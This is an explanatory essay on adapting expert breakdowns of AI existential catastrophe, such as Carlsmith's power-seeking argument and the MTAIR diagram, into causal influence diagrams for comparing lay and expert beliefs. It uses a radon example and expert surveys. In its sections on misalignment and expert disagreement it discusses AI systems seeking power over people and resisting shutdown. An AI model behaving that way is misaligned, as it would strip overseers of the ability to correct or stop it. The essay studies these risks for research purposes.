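# Causal breakdowns of AI catastrophe as the expert model for comparing lay beliefs

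## What an expert reference model is and how influence diagrams work

An expert reference model is a diagram of what experts believe causes a hazard. Researchers draw one to compare with lay accounts of how the hazard arises, given in interviews or surveys by people without specialist training. They have done this for radon, vaccines, river floods, HIV and many other subjects. No standard diagram exists for catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI). The gravest form, existential catastrophe, is human extinction or another permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Several researchers have divided such a catastrophe into causes or steps for other purposes, mostly to estimate its probability or find where they disagree. Anyone who wants to study public beliefs about AI risk could borrow one of these breakdowns if it can serve as an expert model.

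### The expert model in the mental-models approach

That work is part of the mental-models approach to risk communication, which a group at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s. Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues describe the steps in *Risk Communication* (2002). The researcher draws a diagram of the relevant expert knowledge, interviews lay people with open questions, and compares their answers with the diagram. The researcher then surveys a larger sample to find out how common the beliefs from the interviews are, and finally writes messages and tests them on readers.

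Researchers use the expert model at nearly every step of this process. Interviewers base their later, more specific questions on it, analysts use it to identify what an interviewee left out, and writers choose the message's content from those gaps. In *Assessing what to address in science communication*, Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom (2013) describe interviews from the early 1990s that began by simply asking people to talk about climate change. People mentioned the ozone hole, spray cans and carbon dioxide, but rarely energy use. Analysts can identify that omission as a gap only if the expert model includes energy use. If the experts leave a cause out of the model, analysts won't notice that interviewees omitted it too, unless an interviewee happens to mention it.

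The expert model need not match what any single expert has in mind. The handbook's chapter *Creating an Expert Model of the Risk* describes drawing the model as a creative act that makes experts reflect on the structure of their own field. It also warns that experts know far more than the audience needs, and that what to include should depend on the decision the audience faces. For example, a householder deciding whether to test for radon doesn't need to know most of nuclear physics.

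Some researchers fill in the diagram by interviewing specialists, and others by reviewing the literature, as *A qualitative study of the knowledge, attitudes, and behaviors of people exposed to diesel exhaust at work in British Columbia* did. *How Dutch orthopedic healthcare professionals perceive antibiotic resistance* drafted a diagram from public health web pages and then improved it in discussions with experts. It combined two techniques: following the biological mechanism from exposure to effect, and listing every relevant factor before working out how the factors connect.

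The evidence that the method produces better messages is favourable but limited. A scoping review, *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, found over 100 papers that applied the approach, of which only 12 tested a resulting message against a control. All 12 reported a benefit on at least some measures, most often knowledge, and five assigned participants at random. The comparison depends on the assumption, stated in the review, that the expert model is technically more accurate than the public's. Few people would dispute this for radon.

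### A small diagram: radon in a house

Radon is a radioactive gas that forms in rock and soil, seeps into houses and can cause lung cancer. *Exposure Pathways*, a training text from a US health agency, notes that only a test can detect radon and that water from some private wells brings more of it indoors. A householder must decide whether to test and, if the reading is high, whether to install a fan that draws the gas out from under the floor.

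An influence diagram of this problem consists of nodes, which stand for uncertain quantities, decisions or outcomes, and arrows, which show what influences what. In the notation that Marks (2004) teaches, ovals hold uncertain quantities, rectangles hold decisions and diamonds hold the values at stake. A simple version has these arrows:

- from "radon in the soil" and "cracks in the foundation" to "indoor radon this winter"
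- from "indoor radon this winter" to "test reading"
- from "test reading" to the decision "install a fan?"
- from "install a fan?" and "indoor radon this winter" to "indoor radon next winter"
- from "indoor radon next winter" and "smoking" to "lung cancer"
- from "lung cancer" and "install a fan?" to the householder's welfare, since illness and fans both have costs

Each oval has a table of conditional probabilities, which are the probabilities of one thing given that another is true. The table covers every combination of values of the node's parents, the nodes with arrows into it. The table for indoor radon this winter might look as follows (the numbers are illustrative).

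| Radon in the soil | Foundation | Probability that indoor radon is high |
|---|---|---|
| High | Cracked | 80% |
| High | Sound | 20% |
| Low | Cracked | 5% |
| Low | Sound | 1% |

Suppose that 30 per cent of houses in a district stand on high-radon soil, and that half of all houses have cracked foundations, whatever their soil. Weighting each row by how often it occurs gives 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.35 × 0.05 + 0.35 × 0.01, so about 17 per cent of houses have high indoor radon. We can also use these figures to reason from effect to cause. Of the houses with high indoor radon, about 88 per cent stand on high-radon soil.

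The general rule, which Shachter, in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, states in full, is that the probability of any complete state of affairs equals the product of each node's probability given its parents. Writing S for soil, F for foundation, R for indoor radon this winter and T for the test reading:

P(S, F, R, T) = P(S) × P(F) × P(R | S, F) × P(T | R)

If each of the four variables has two possible values, a full list of their joint probabilities needs 15 separate numbers. The diagram needs only eight because some arrows are absent. For example, there is no arrow from soil to test reading, so the soil can affect the reading only through the air in the house. Anyone who already knows the indoor level learns nothing more about the reading from the soil.

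Leaving out an arrow therefore commits the person drawing the diagram to more than including one does, because an arrow only allows for an influence, which may turn out to be nil. Shachter illustrates the harm a wrong omission can do with an example from contract bidding. The accepted model assumed, without saying so, that a company that knew its own bid could learn nothing more about a contract's value from its rivals' bids. Analysts found the mistake in 1971, after oil companies had overpaid by millions of dollars for leases on the Gulf Coast. In a diagram, anyone could have seen the missing arrow and questioned it.

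Arrows into a decision node instead show what the decision maker will know when choosing, so the arrow from "test reading" to "install a fan?" means that the householder sees the reading first. A node's shape depends on whose decision the diagram models. The choice about the fan is a rectangle in a diagram for the householder, but an oval in one for a health agency planning a testing campaign, because the agency is uncertain what the householder will choose.

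The diagram includes two winters because an influence diagram has to be acyclic, meaning that no path of arrows leads back to its starting node. With a single node for indoor radon, the arrows would run from radon to reading, from reading to fan, and from fan back to radon. There would be no order in which to fill in the tables, because each would depend on another in the loop. The usual remedy is to draw the quantity more than once, with a date for each node. Shachter does this with prices and quantities in a market, which continually affect each other, by drawing them as a sequence over time.

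In *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023), Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff describe an arrow as showing when knowledge of one factor should change predictions of another. Such an arrow need not be causal. Shachter draws a fuel tank and its gauge with the arrow in either direction, and both drawings are equally good for prediction. Only the arrow from tank to gauge is causal, because filling the tank moves the needle but pushing the needle doesn't add fuel. In general, an arrow is causal if it still holds when someone takes control of the node at its tail. Messages about a hazard are supposed to help people prevent it, so an expert reference model needs causal arrows.

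### What the comparison turns up

Suppose interviewers now talk to householders about radon. One householder knows that the gas causes cancer and that kits can measure it, but never mentions the ground under the house. Her account lacks the soil node, and she may see no reason why her new, clean home should have a problem. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom report a real case of a missing concept from interviews about childhood vaccination. People described how a vaccine protects the vaccinated child but left out herd immunity, the protection a community gains when most of its members are immune.

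Other errors concern a link between two factors. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff found that people thought radon was a lasting contaminant, like the toxic material at a waste site, when a householder can easily get rid of it. A diagram of this belief would have no arrow from "install a fan?" to "indoor radon next winter", and without that link there is little point in testing. In *Risk Perceptions* (1997), Bostrom reports that some people trace indoor radon mainly to mining waste, although soil gas is the main source for most households. Mining waste can give off radon, so their mistake is about the strength of the link, and a diagram that shows only whether an arrow is present would not reveal it.

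Lay people also raise factors that the experts left out of their diagram. A householder might refuse to test for radon because a high reading could lower the price of the house. This concern isn't a mistake about radon, and it bears directly on the decision, so it should be added to the expert model as a node. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff make such additions part of the procedure. They cite a Kenyan study of a disinfectant dip for poultry carcasses, in which the experts had not known that consumers avoided treated birds for fear of the chemicals.

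Telling an error from a difference of opinion is harder. Bostrom gives the example of people who say they can feel the electric and magnetic fields beneath a power line. Very strong fields do cause sensations, so the claim could be seen as a disagreement about which circumstances matter. But because the physics was settled, Bostrom could judge it a misconception on the grounds that hardly anyone encounters fields that strong in daily life.

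### Causal diagrams, argument maps and fault trees

An argument map is easy to mistake for a causal diagram because both use boxes and arrows. In an argument map, the boxes contain claims, and an arrow means that one claim is a reason to believe another. A high test reading is a reason to believe that a house has a radon problem, so the arrow runs from the reading to the problem, even though the radon causes the reading. A neighbour's high reading is also a reason to believe it, although neither house affects the other. A causal diagram would trace both readings to the soil the houses share. A sound argument map may therefore not show a householder what to change.

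A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works down through the combinations of failures that would be enough to cause it, joined by "and" and "or". Prolonged exposure to radon requires that the gas gets in and that the remedy fails, and the remedy fails if nobody tests, or the kit gives a false low reading, or the fan breaks. Fault trees suit engineered systems with known parts, but they are weaker at handling a failure that affects several parts at once. Shachter illustrates this with a burglar alarm whose two sensors share a power supply. Suppose each sensor has a 5 per cent chance of a fault of its own, and the power supply also has a 5 per cent chance of failing. Each sensor is then out of action about 10 per cent of the time. Someone who treated the two as independent would put the chance of losing both at about 1 per cent, when it is actually about 5 per cent. Engineers can extend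 a fault tree to include common causes, but an influence diagram represents the shared supply directly, as a node with two arrows out of it.

These differences matter for AI because the best-known breakdowns of AI catastrophe began as arguments. A premise such as "developers will have strong incentives to build such systems" can be read as a reason to expect catastrophe or as a cause of it, and an expert reference model should include it only as a cause.

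### Why AI catastrophe is an unusual case

Radon kills people every year, and anyone with a kit can measure it. An AI catastrophe has not happened, so there are no past cases from which to draw the arrows or fill in the tables. Fischhoff and Merz, in *The Inconvenient Public*, argue that expert judgement deserves most trust where experts get prompt, unambiguous feedback. Weather forecasters get such feedback, and when they are 70 per cent confident of rain, it rains almost exactly 70 per cent of the time. People forecasting the end of human control over the future have had no feedback of this kind.

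There is also no accepted expert model of AI catastrophe to copy. Even in early 2021, while the science of COVID-19 was still changing, *Differences in comprehending and acting on pandemic health risk information* could take its expert model from the web pages of a national public health institute. No institution has that standing on AI catastrophe. Specialists disagree about its causes and its probability, with estimates ranging from near zero to near one. A lay person who disagrees with one expert's diagram may fully agree with another's, which undercuts the assumption that the expert model is more accurate than the lay person's.

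A diagram can still be useful despite these limits. Fischhoff and Merz discuss probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use to estimate the reliability of a new system from data on its components. They urge particular caution when analysts use it to estimate the size of a risk rather than to clarify how the parts relate, and they warn that uncritical use can create an illusion of understanding. A researcher comparing a diagram with lay accounts mainly needs the relations, and can leave the probability tables empty.

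The causal relations to be drawn in the diagram fall into three broad routes to catastrophe. Misalignment is when an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, for instance by resisting shutdown to finish a task. Misuse is when people deliberately use AI to cause great harm, such as by using a model to help design a pathogen. Structural risk is harm that arises from how AI changes incentives, competition and institutions, rather than from a single faulty system or malicious user. For example, rival companies might each hand more decisions to machines because any company that held back would lose.

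Two kinds of existing breakdown could serve as the expert model. A premise chain is an argument that reaches catastrophe through a series of steps, each assumed to depend on the ones before it. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI has six such steps, and multiplying their conditional probabilities gives a probability of catastrophe. In a collaborative influence diagram, several people map the uncertain quantities relevant to the outcome and draw arrows between them. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) made one to show where disagreements about AI risk come from.

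## Fixing the outcome, the time span and the tests for the model

The radon diagram was easy to limit because it only had to include what mattered to the householder's decision. Members of the public have no equivalent of the radon fan for AI, but they can vote, support or oppose a law, choose where to work and decide how much to rely on AI themselves. A diagram for them has to connect such choices to a catastrophe, so the researcher must first decide which catastrophe to cover, from which causes, by what date and in how much detail.

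These choices also affect the probabilities people give, so two experts can publish different figures while agreeing about how the world works. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" in published estimates can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe in general.

### The outcome

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes. In extinction, no living human remains. In irreversible collapse, people survive but can never rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people may be numerous and even prosperous, but have lost all real influence over the future and any means of regaining it.

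Each outcome needs different nodes. People live in many places and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, so a diagram that ends in extinction must include the reasons no group survives. Disempowerment could happen without a disaster, for example if institutions handed over one decision after another to AI systems until nobody could take them back. A diagram with extinction as its only outcome would omit that process unless it went on to kill everyone.

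Mass casualties are another possible outcome, and they need a threshold. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together forecasters and specialists, used the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. Such an event could lead to extinction or collapse, but the survivors might also recover, so it works best as an intermediate node before the other outcomes.

One person's estimate can depend heavily on the outcome chosen. In 2023, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano put the chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI at 20 per cent, and the chance that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future in the same period at 46 per cent.

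### The causes that count

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers only catastrophes in which misaligned AI systems seek power over people. He leaves out those in which AI empowers the wrong humans, and those in which misaligned systems do fatal harm without seeking power. His six premises also don't cover every power-seeking case. For example, researchers might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without the strong incentives that his second premise requires. For such cases, he would add a percentage point or two to his original estimate of 5 per cent.

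The forecaster Eli Lifland, who reviewed Carlsmith's argument, gave 30 per cent for its scenario by 2070 but about 35 to 40 per cent for any existential catastrophe caused by AI. Between a seventh and a quarter of his wider figure therefore comes from routes outside the six steps. Christiano's 20 per cent for mass death consists of 11 points for AI takeover and 9 for other causes, such as more destructive wars or terrorism, so a diagram limited to takeover would leave out nearly half of the risk he sees.

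The researcher also has to decide whether the model includes efforts to prevent the catastrophe. Christiano put the probability of takeover by AI systems that humans build at 15 per cent, but at about 50 per cent if nobody tried to avoid it, though he admitted that "no effort" is hard to define. A diagram that assumes no effort leaves out safety testing, regulation and shutdown. These are among the few things public opinion could affect, so a model for the public should include them.

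People who see only one version of a question don't always adjust their answers to its scope. The survey of AI researchers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) randomly gave each respondent one of three wordings. The first covered extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from future AI advances, the second narrowed the cause to an inability to control AI, and the third added a limit of 100 years. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, the median was 5 or 10 per cent for every wording. The two narrower events can't be more probable than the general one, but they could be much less probable, and the medians show no such drop. Perhaps many respondents gave a round number for AI risk in general. Lifland and Christiano, by contrast, considered several versions side by side. An interviewer therefore needs to ask what outcome and causes someone has in mind when they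 say AI could "end humanity", rather than assume they match the diagram's.

Comparisons between different surveys are harder to interpret. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked an audience at Harvard University a version of the general question with the word "unimpeded" added in brackets. The mean answer before the event was 50.5 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent among the AI researchers. But the audience had chosen to attend, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years later, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap came from the extra word.

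### The time span

Carlsmith chose 2070 because he and many of his readers, or their children, should live to see whether he was right. He notes that a later date would raise his estimate. The forecasting company Good Judgment put two questions with different dates to superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy on shorter-term questions, and their estimate was higher for the later date. They gave 1 per cent for Carlsmith's scenario and 6 per cent for a later-dated question about a catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. The questions also differed in ways other than the date.

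| | Carlsmith's scenario | Out-of-control AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 2070 | 2200 |
| Assumed from the start | Nothing | AGI exists by 2070 |
| Kind of AI | Systems that plan, understand power and outperform people at important tasks | AGI |
| Route | All six premises hold | Any loss of control of AGI |
| Outcome | Existential catastrophe through the disempowerment of nearly everyone | Extinction, or a drastic loss of future potential |
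| Median answer | 1% | 6% |

The same group put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40 per cent. Multiplying 0.40 by 6 per cent gives a 2.4 per cent chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and control over it fails catastrophically by 2200. This is rough, because the product of a group's median estimates need not equal its median estimate for the combined outcome. It suggests that assuming AGI accounts for about half of the sixfold difference, in proportional terms, and the later date and looser definitions account for the rest.

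A longer span can also bring people who disagree closer together. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* compares forecasts from a group concerned about AI and a group sceptical of the danger. Their forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100 were roughly 20 percentage points apart. When they considered the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including major population decline and very low well-being, the sceptics' median was 30 per cent and the concerned group's was 40 per cent. The outcome and the span changed together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed to the narrower gap.

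A longer time span mainly adds repetition to the diagram. If the model stops in 2035, an accident and the government's response to it may each need only one node. By 2100 there could be several rounds of accidents, new laws and new systems, and an acyclic diagram needs a dated node for each round that matters. A short span tends to exclude slow routes to catastrophe, because a gradual transfer of decisions to AI might be under way in 2035 but far from permanent.

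### The level of detail

Carlsmith also wrote a three-premise version of his six-premise argument. Both versions give a probability of about 5 per cent, though he deliberately kept his numbers consistent. The shorter version has no separate premise about incentives to build powerful systems, so a diagram based on it would have no node for an interviewee's remark that companies are chasing profits.

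But more detail isn't always better. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) observes that researchers have described the pathways from loss of control to catastrophe only in general terms, so a diagram with 20 nodes between those two points would mostly show what its author imagined. A sensible rule is to split a node only when people could hold different beliefs about its parts and would act differently as a result.

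Wide boundaries are safer for a model that will be compared with lay accounts, because an analyst can set a route aside later but can't compare an interviewee's account with a route missing from the model. This is a reason to include extinction, collapse and disempowerment as separate outcomes, and to include any cause in which AI plays an essential part. The end of this century is a reasonable time limit, since it leaves time for slow routes and some people alive today will see it.

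### Seven tests for a candidate model

A breakdown with the right scope may still be unsuitable for comparing beliefs. The tests below apply to any candidate breakdown, and a researcher should decide what counts as passing before looking at the results.

| Test | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|
| Arrows mean causation | For every arrow, the researcher can say how changing the factor at its tail would affect the factor at its head |
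| Doubters accept the structure | Experts who think catastrophe very unlikely can express their view through the probabilities alone, without redrawing the diagram |
| The main routes are present | A reader can trace each scenario on a list fixed in advance from its start to an outcome |
| Nodes have ordinary names | People outside the field can explain each node correctly after reading only its label |
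| Some nodes are open to change | Every route includes something that people, companies or governments could do differently |
| Two coders agree | Two analysts working separately assign most interview statements to the same nodes, well beyond what chance would produce |
| The model is dated and revisable | Its makers give a date and list findings that would lead them to redraw it |

Multiplying probabilities can't establish that arrows are causal. Sienicki and Sienicki split the risk into the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe and the probability that it becomes permanent. They point out that the multiplication rule holds whatever connects the two events, so each arrow needs its own argument. For example, a causal arrow from "hundreds of AI scientists sign a warning" to "catastrophe" would imply that silencing the scientists reduces the risk. The warning may be evidence of danger,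 but it doesn't cause the catastrophe.

Doubters' acceptance of the diagram matters because many disagreements are about what AI is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts a view of AI as a tool without goals of its own with a view of AI as an agent that will develop drives for self-preservation and control. Among experts who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods of supervising AI on work that people can't easily check), 15 per cent agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of those less familiar with the term. Familiarity may have changed their minds, or worried people may be more likely to learn the term. Either way, if the diagram assumes that AI systems resist shutdown, an analyst will record a lay person's "just switch it off" as ignorance, even though a substantial minority of experts believe the same.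 A node for whether people can shut the system down, with both answers possible, would let everyone use the same diagram.

If the expert model leaves out a route to catastrophe, lay people who mention that route can seem to be off the subject. For example, a diagram that contains only misalignment has no place for an interviewee's fear that terrorists will use AI to design a virus. Yet the *International AI Safety Report* states that catastrophe is possible without loss of control. A list of routes to check for could start with the four causes that Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, takes from Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside: malicious use, an AI race, organisational failures and rogue AI. Kauk had 241 language models choose the most likely cause of extinction or permanent disempowerment. They chose rogue AI in 88 per cent of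 answers and malicious use in almost none. They could choose only one cause, so they might well have included the others in a longer list. Still, anyone who drafts a diagram with a language model's help should check that it isn't nearly all about rogue AI.

The nodes need ordinary names because interviewers have to ask about them. Carlsmith writes of "practically PS-misaligned" systems, meaning ones that would seek power in unintended ways in situations they actually encounter. People don't know the phrase, so an interviewer who used it wouldn't learn what they believe about such systems. Specialists can also interpret technical terms differently. One superforecaster gave two sets of forecasts for Carlsmith's premises, based on different definitions of "strategic awareness".

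How a node is defined also affects its probability. Good Judgment's superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a 40 per cent chance, but *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in the persuasion tournament gave it 13 per cent. The tournament's definition required cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or a comparably profound change. The two groups were not identical, so the definition may explain only part of the gap. Analysts therefore need a precise definition for each plain label.

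The diagram is of little use for writing messages unless it includes nodes that someone could change. A diagram that goes straight from "AI becomes smarter than people" to "people lose control" shows readers nothing they could do. Adding "a company releases a system that failed its safety tests" gives them an event that a law, a regulator or an employee could prevent. Carlsmith expressly does not address which interventions are available, so anyone who adapts his premises will have to add such nodes.

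Agreement between coders shows whether the categories are clear enough to use for counting responses. One analyst might file the remark "they'll cut corners to beat the Chinese" under incentives to build AI, another under competition and a third under poor safety testing. If the researcher never checks whether coders agree, a finding that 60 per cent of the public worries about competition could depend mostly on who did the coding.

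A model of AI risk goes out of date much faster than one of radon. Carlsmith raised his own estimate from about 5 per cent to over 10 per cent within 13 months of making his report public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a panel that revisited a question after less than a year. The model's structure can go out of date too. In 2021 Carlsmith could reasonably doubt whether AI that makes and carries out plans would be useful enough for companies to build, but they now sell such systems widely. An analyst using an undated diagram from that time might mark an interviewee who treats the matter as settled as overconfident.

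Some of these tests conflict. Adding routes makes a diagram more complete but gives coders more chances to disagree. Some failures are also easier to repair than others. A researcher can rename a node in an afternoon, but may have to start again if the arrows stand for reasons instead of causes or if doubters reject the structure.

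## Deciding whose expertise the model should represent

It hardly matters which radon specialist the researcher asks, because they would all draw much the same diagram. Specialists on AI catastrophe would draw different diagrams, and none of them studies the whole route from building a system to losing control of the future. Suppose a company releases a model early because a rival is close behind, a terrorist uses the model to design a pathogen, and the pathogen spreads worldwide. A scholar of institutions knows most about the early release, machine-learning researchers about what the model can do, and biologists about the outbreak. The researcher has to find experts for each part of the diagram and decide what to draw when they disagree.

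### What each group can and cannot know

AI safety researchers study how advanced AI could escape human control and how to prevent it. Severin Field, who surveyed AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, argues that skill in building AI doesn't make someone an expert on its safety. He quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who points out that a software developer isn't necessarily a cybersecurity expert. But many people enter the field of AI safety because they already fear a disaster, and Yampolskiy puts the probability of one at 99 per cent. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object that the field has put speculative, long-term dangers ahead of more immediate harms that affect people unequally.

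Machine-learning researchers in general know how developers train current systems and where those systems fail. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys by AI Impacts, argues that policy always rests on guesses about the future, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than unstated ones. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, doubts that most respondents do a careful risk analysis. Researchers' views can also shift quickly. Between surveys in 2022 and 2023, the median date by which they gave human-level AI a 50 per cent chance moved from 2060 to 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

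Forecasters have a record that anyone can check. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites work by Barbara Mellers and colleagues showing that superforecasters stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical questions. That success may not carry over to questions about human extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group whose median forecasts for benchmarks of AI research skill were mostly right. Three-quarters of the same group also put the chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes above 10 per cent, but their success with benchmarks is only weak evidence that they are right about this. For drawing a causal diagram, forecasters' reasons are more useful than their numbers. Participants in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their forecasts in its first three surveys.

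Specialists in biosecurity, cybersecurity and international relations know what can keep a dangerous capability from causing harm. Dietterich would rather fund careful research on each risk than poll people about all of them, and such research would need these specialists. A virologist can judge which steps a terrorist with a pathogen's design would still find difficult, but has no special knowledge of whether an AI model will make those steps easy by 2035.

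Social scientists who study institutions can explain why a regulator misses a warning or why a firm hands decisions to software it doesn't understand. O'Donovan and colleagues, who work in this tradition, argue that people with political or financial stakes in a technology are poor judges of its risks. They rely on the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who found that those closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step removed. His finding is also a reason to interview both the builders and the people who study them. Because social scientists learn mainly from institutions that have existed, they may have little relevant evidence if AI systems come to run organisations.

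Some researchers reject the catastrophe framing altogether. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at effectively zero, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a "normal technology". The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven regretted taking part in an AI Impacts survey because its questions raised extinction without specifying a mechanism. An expert reference model has to specify one, so critics like van Erven would be valuable on the panel. But recruiting them is difficult. Dietterich read the same survey's questions and declined to answer. Field offers a reason to give doubters less weight: their scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it.

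### Whether unfamiliarity explains doubt

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 replies. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were safety researchers. He recruited most of the safety researchers through a single fellowship in Cambridge. Respondents rated their familiarity with eight technical terms, four of them from AI safety, and their agreement with nine statements. Each then read one of four articles, assigned at random, and rated the statements again. The table gives the results from before they read the articles, with average agreement on a scale from 1 to 5.

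| Statement | Share agreeing | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
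| Future AI systems will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The groups differ far more about switching AI off than about whether it will develop a drive to preserve itself. In a diagram, the arrow from "AI resists shutdown" to "people lose control" would be the more disputed one. The safety researchers' averages should be read with caution, though, because they are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven people gave these ratings.

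Many respondents didn't know the safety terms. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that systems with very different goals tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying in operation. Only 21 per cent knew the term well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had at most heard of it. (Field's abstract wrongly gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it.) Respondents who were least familiar with the terms were the least concerned. The correlation between knowing this term and calling catastrophic risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief.

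Field suspects that not knowing the research keeps concern low. Causation could also run the other way, since worried people may seek out the research and pick up its vocabulary. Field tested the first explanation directly by randomly assigning respondents an article to read. Some read the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the difficulty of aligning AI with human aims, while others read a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. If learning the arguments raises concern, Russell's readers should have become more worried than the comparison group. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but Field found no clear effect of any article. Only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, or about 22 for each article, and reading for a few minutes is very different from knowing the research. The result makes a large, immediate effect unlikely, but a slow one is still possible.

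A larger sample gives little support to the idea that learning the arguments makes people worry, or that worry makes people learn the arguments. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" gave a median probability of 5 per cent for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. Under either explanation, this group should have given a lower figure. A modest difference might still not show up in medians that fall on a round number.

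The correlation Field found between familiarity with safety terms and concern about catastrophic risks may come partly from the few safety researchers in his sample. They knew the terms better than everyone else and, on average, rated the statement "catastrophic risks are overstated" about 1.7 points lower. In a small sample, seven such people can produce a weak correlation even if familiarity and concern are unrelated among the other respondents. Recalculating the correlation without them would show how much of it remains.

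This evidence is too weak to justify giving doubters less weight. A researcher can run a better test while building the model. Panel members mark the arrows they accept, all receive the same briefing on the main arguments from each side, and then mark the arrows again. If doubters now accept arrows they had rejected, unfamiliarity with the arguments was part of the reason they rejected them.

### Who answers the larger surveys

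O'Donovan and colleagues ran one of the largest surveys of AI researchers. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers and analysed 4,260 replies, about 4 per cent of those invited. The survey was only in English, and 77 per cent of respondents worked in universities or research organisations and 81 per cent were men. Grace considers the method weaker than that of her own 2023 survey, which paid participants, did not mention risk in the invitation and had a 15 per cent response rate. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that Grace's survey left out the main conferences on AI and ethics.

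O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the answers by hand.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The paper treats the 3.4 per cent as a corrective to the attention that existential risk receives. The figure doesn't contradict Grace's median of 5 per cent, because someone can give extinction a 5 per cent chance and still worry most about misinformation. It also depends on the categories counted, and adding "alignment and control" and "disempowerment" raises it to as much as 8.4 per cent. Even so, more researchers named malicious use than all three categories combined, which is a good reason to recruit people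 who know how criminals, terrorists and armies might use AI.

Beliefs about the technology affect these answers too. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 5 per cent worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 per cent of those who didn't. A panel chosen from people who expect AGI would therefore lean towards misalignment even before work on the causal diagram began.

Other surveys also measure researchers' expectations and policy preferences rather than the causes of catastrophe. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a 2024 repeat of Grace's survey, which asks about the pace of progress and how good or bad its consequences may be. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (November 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of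 the most advanced systems. That result doesn't identify the causes they fear, since one researcher may want a slowdown because of engineered pandemics and another because of machines that resist control.

### Panels that are too close to the subject or too far from it

Both candidate models come largely from one research community. Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the work on existential risk from AI and helped fund AI Impacts. The MTAIR team published its diagram on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers. This doesn't make their reasoning wrong, and Carlsmith's first estimate of 5 per cent was hardly alarmist. But people seldom spend months modelling a scenario they think is fanciful, so the models come from people who find it plausible. They are likely to add detail where their colleagues disagree, such as on how quickly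 AI will improve, and to leave out what outsiders would question, such as whether courts, insurers or armies would let the process continue.

A researcher could avoid this by choosing experts at random, but most of them would never have studied the question. Only about a tenth of the respondents to Grace's 2023 survey said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them. People usually answer even when they haven't studied a question. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts to rate the risk to the welfare of AI systems on a scale designed for harm to people. Several explained that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question rather than a judgement about the risk's importance, which readers could not have known from the ratings alone.

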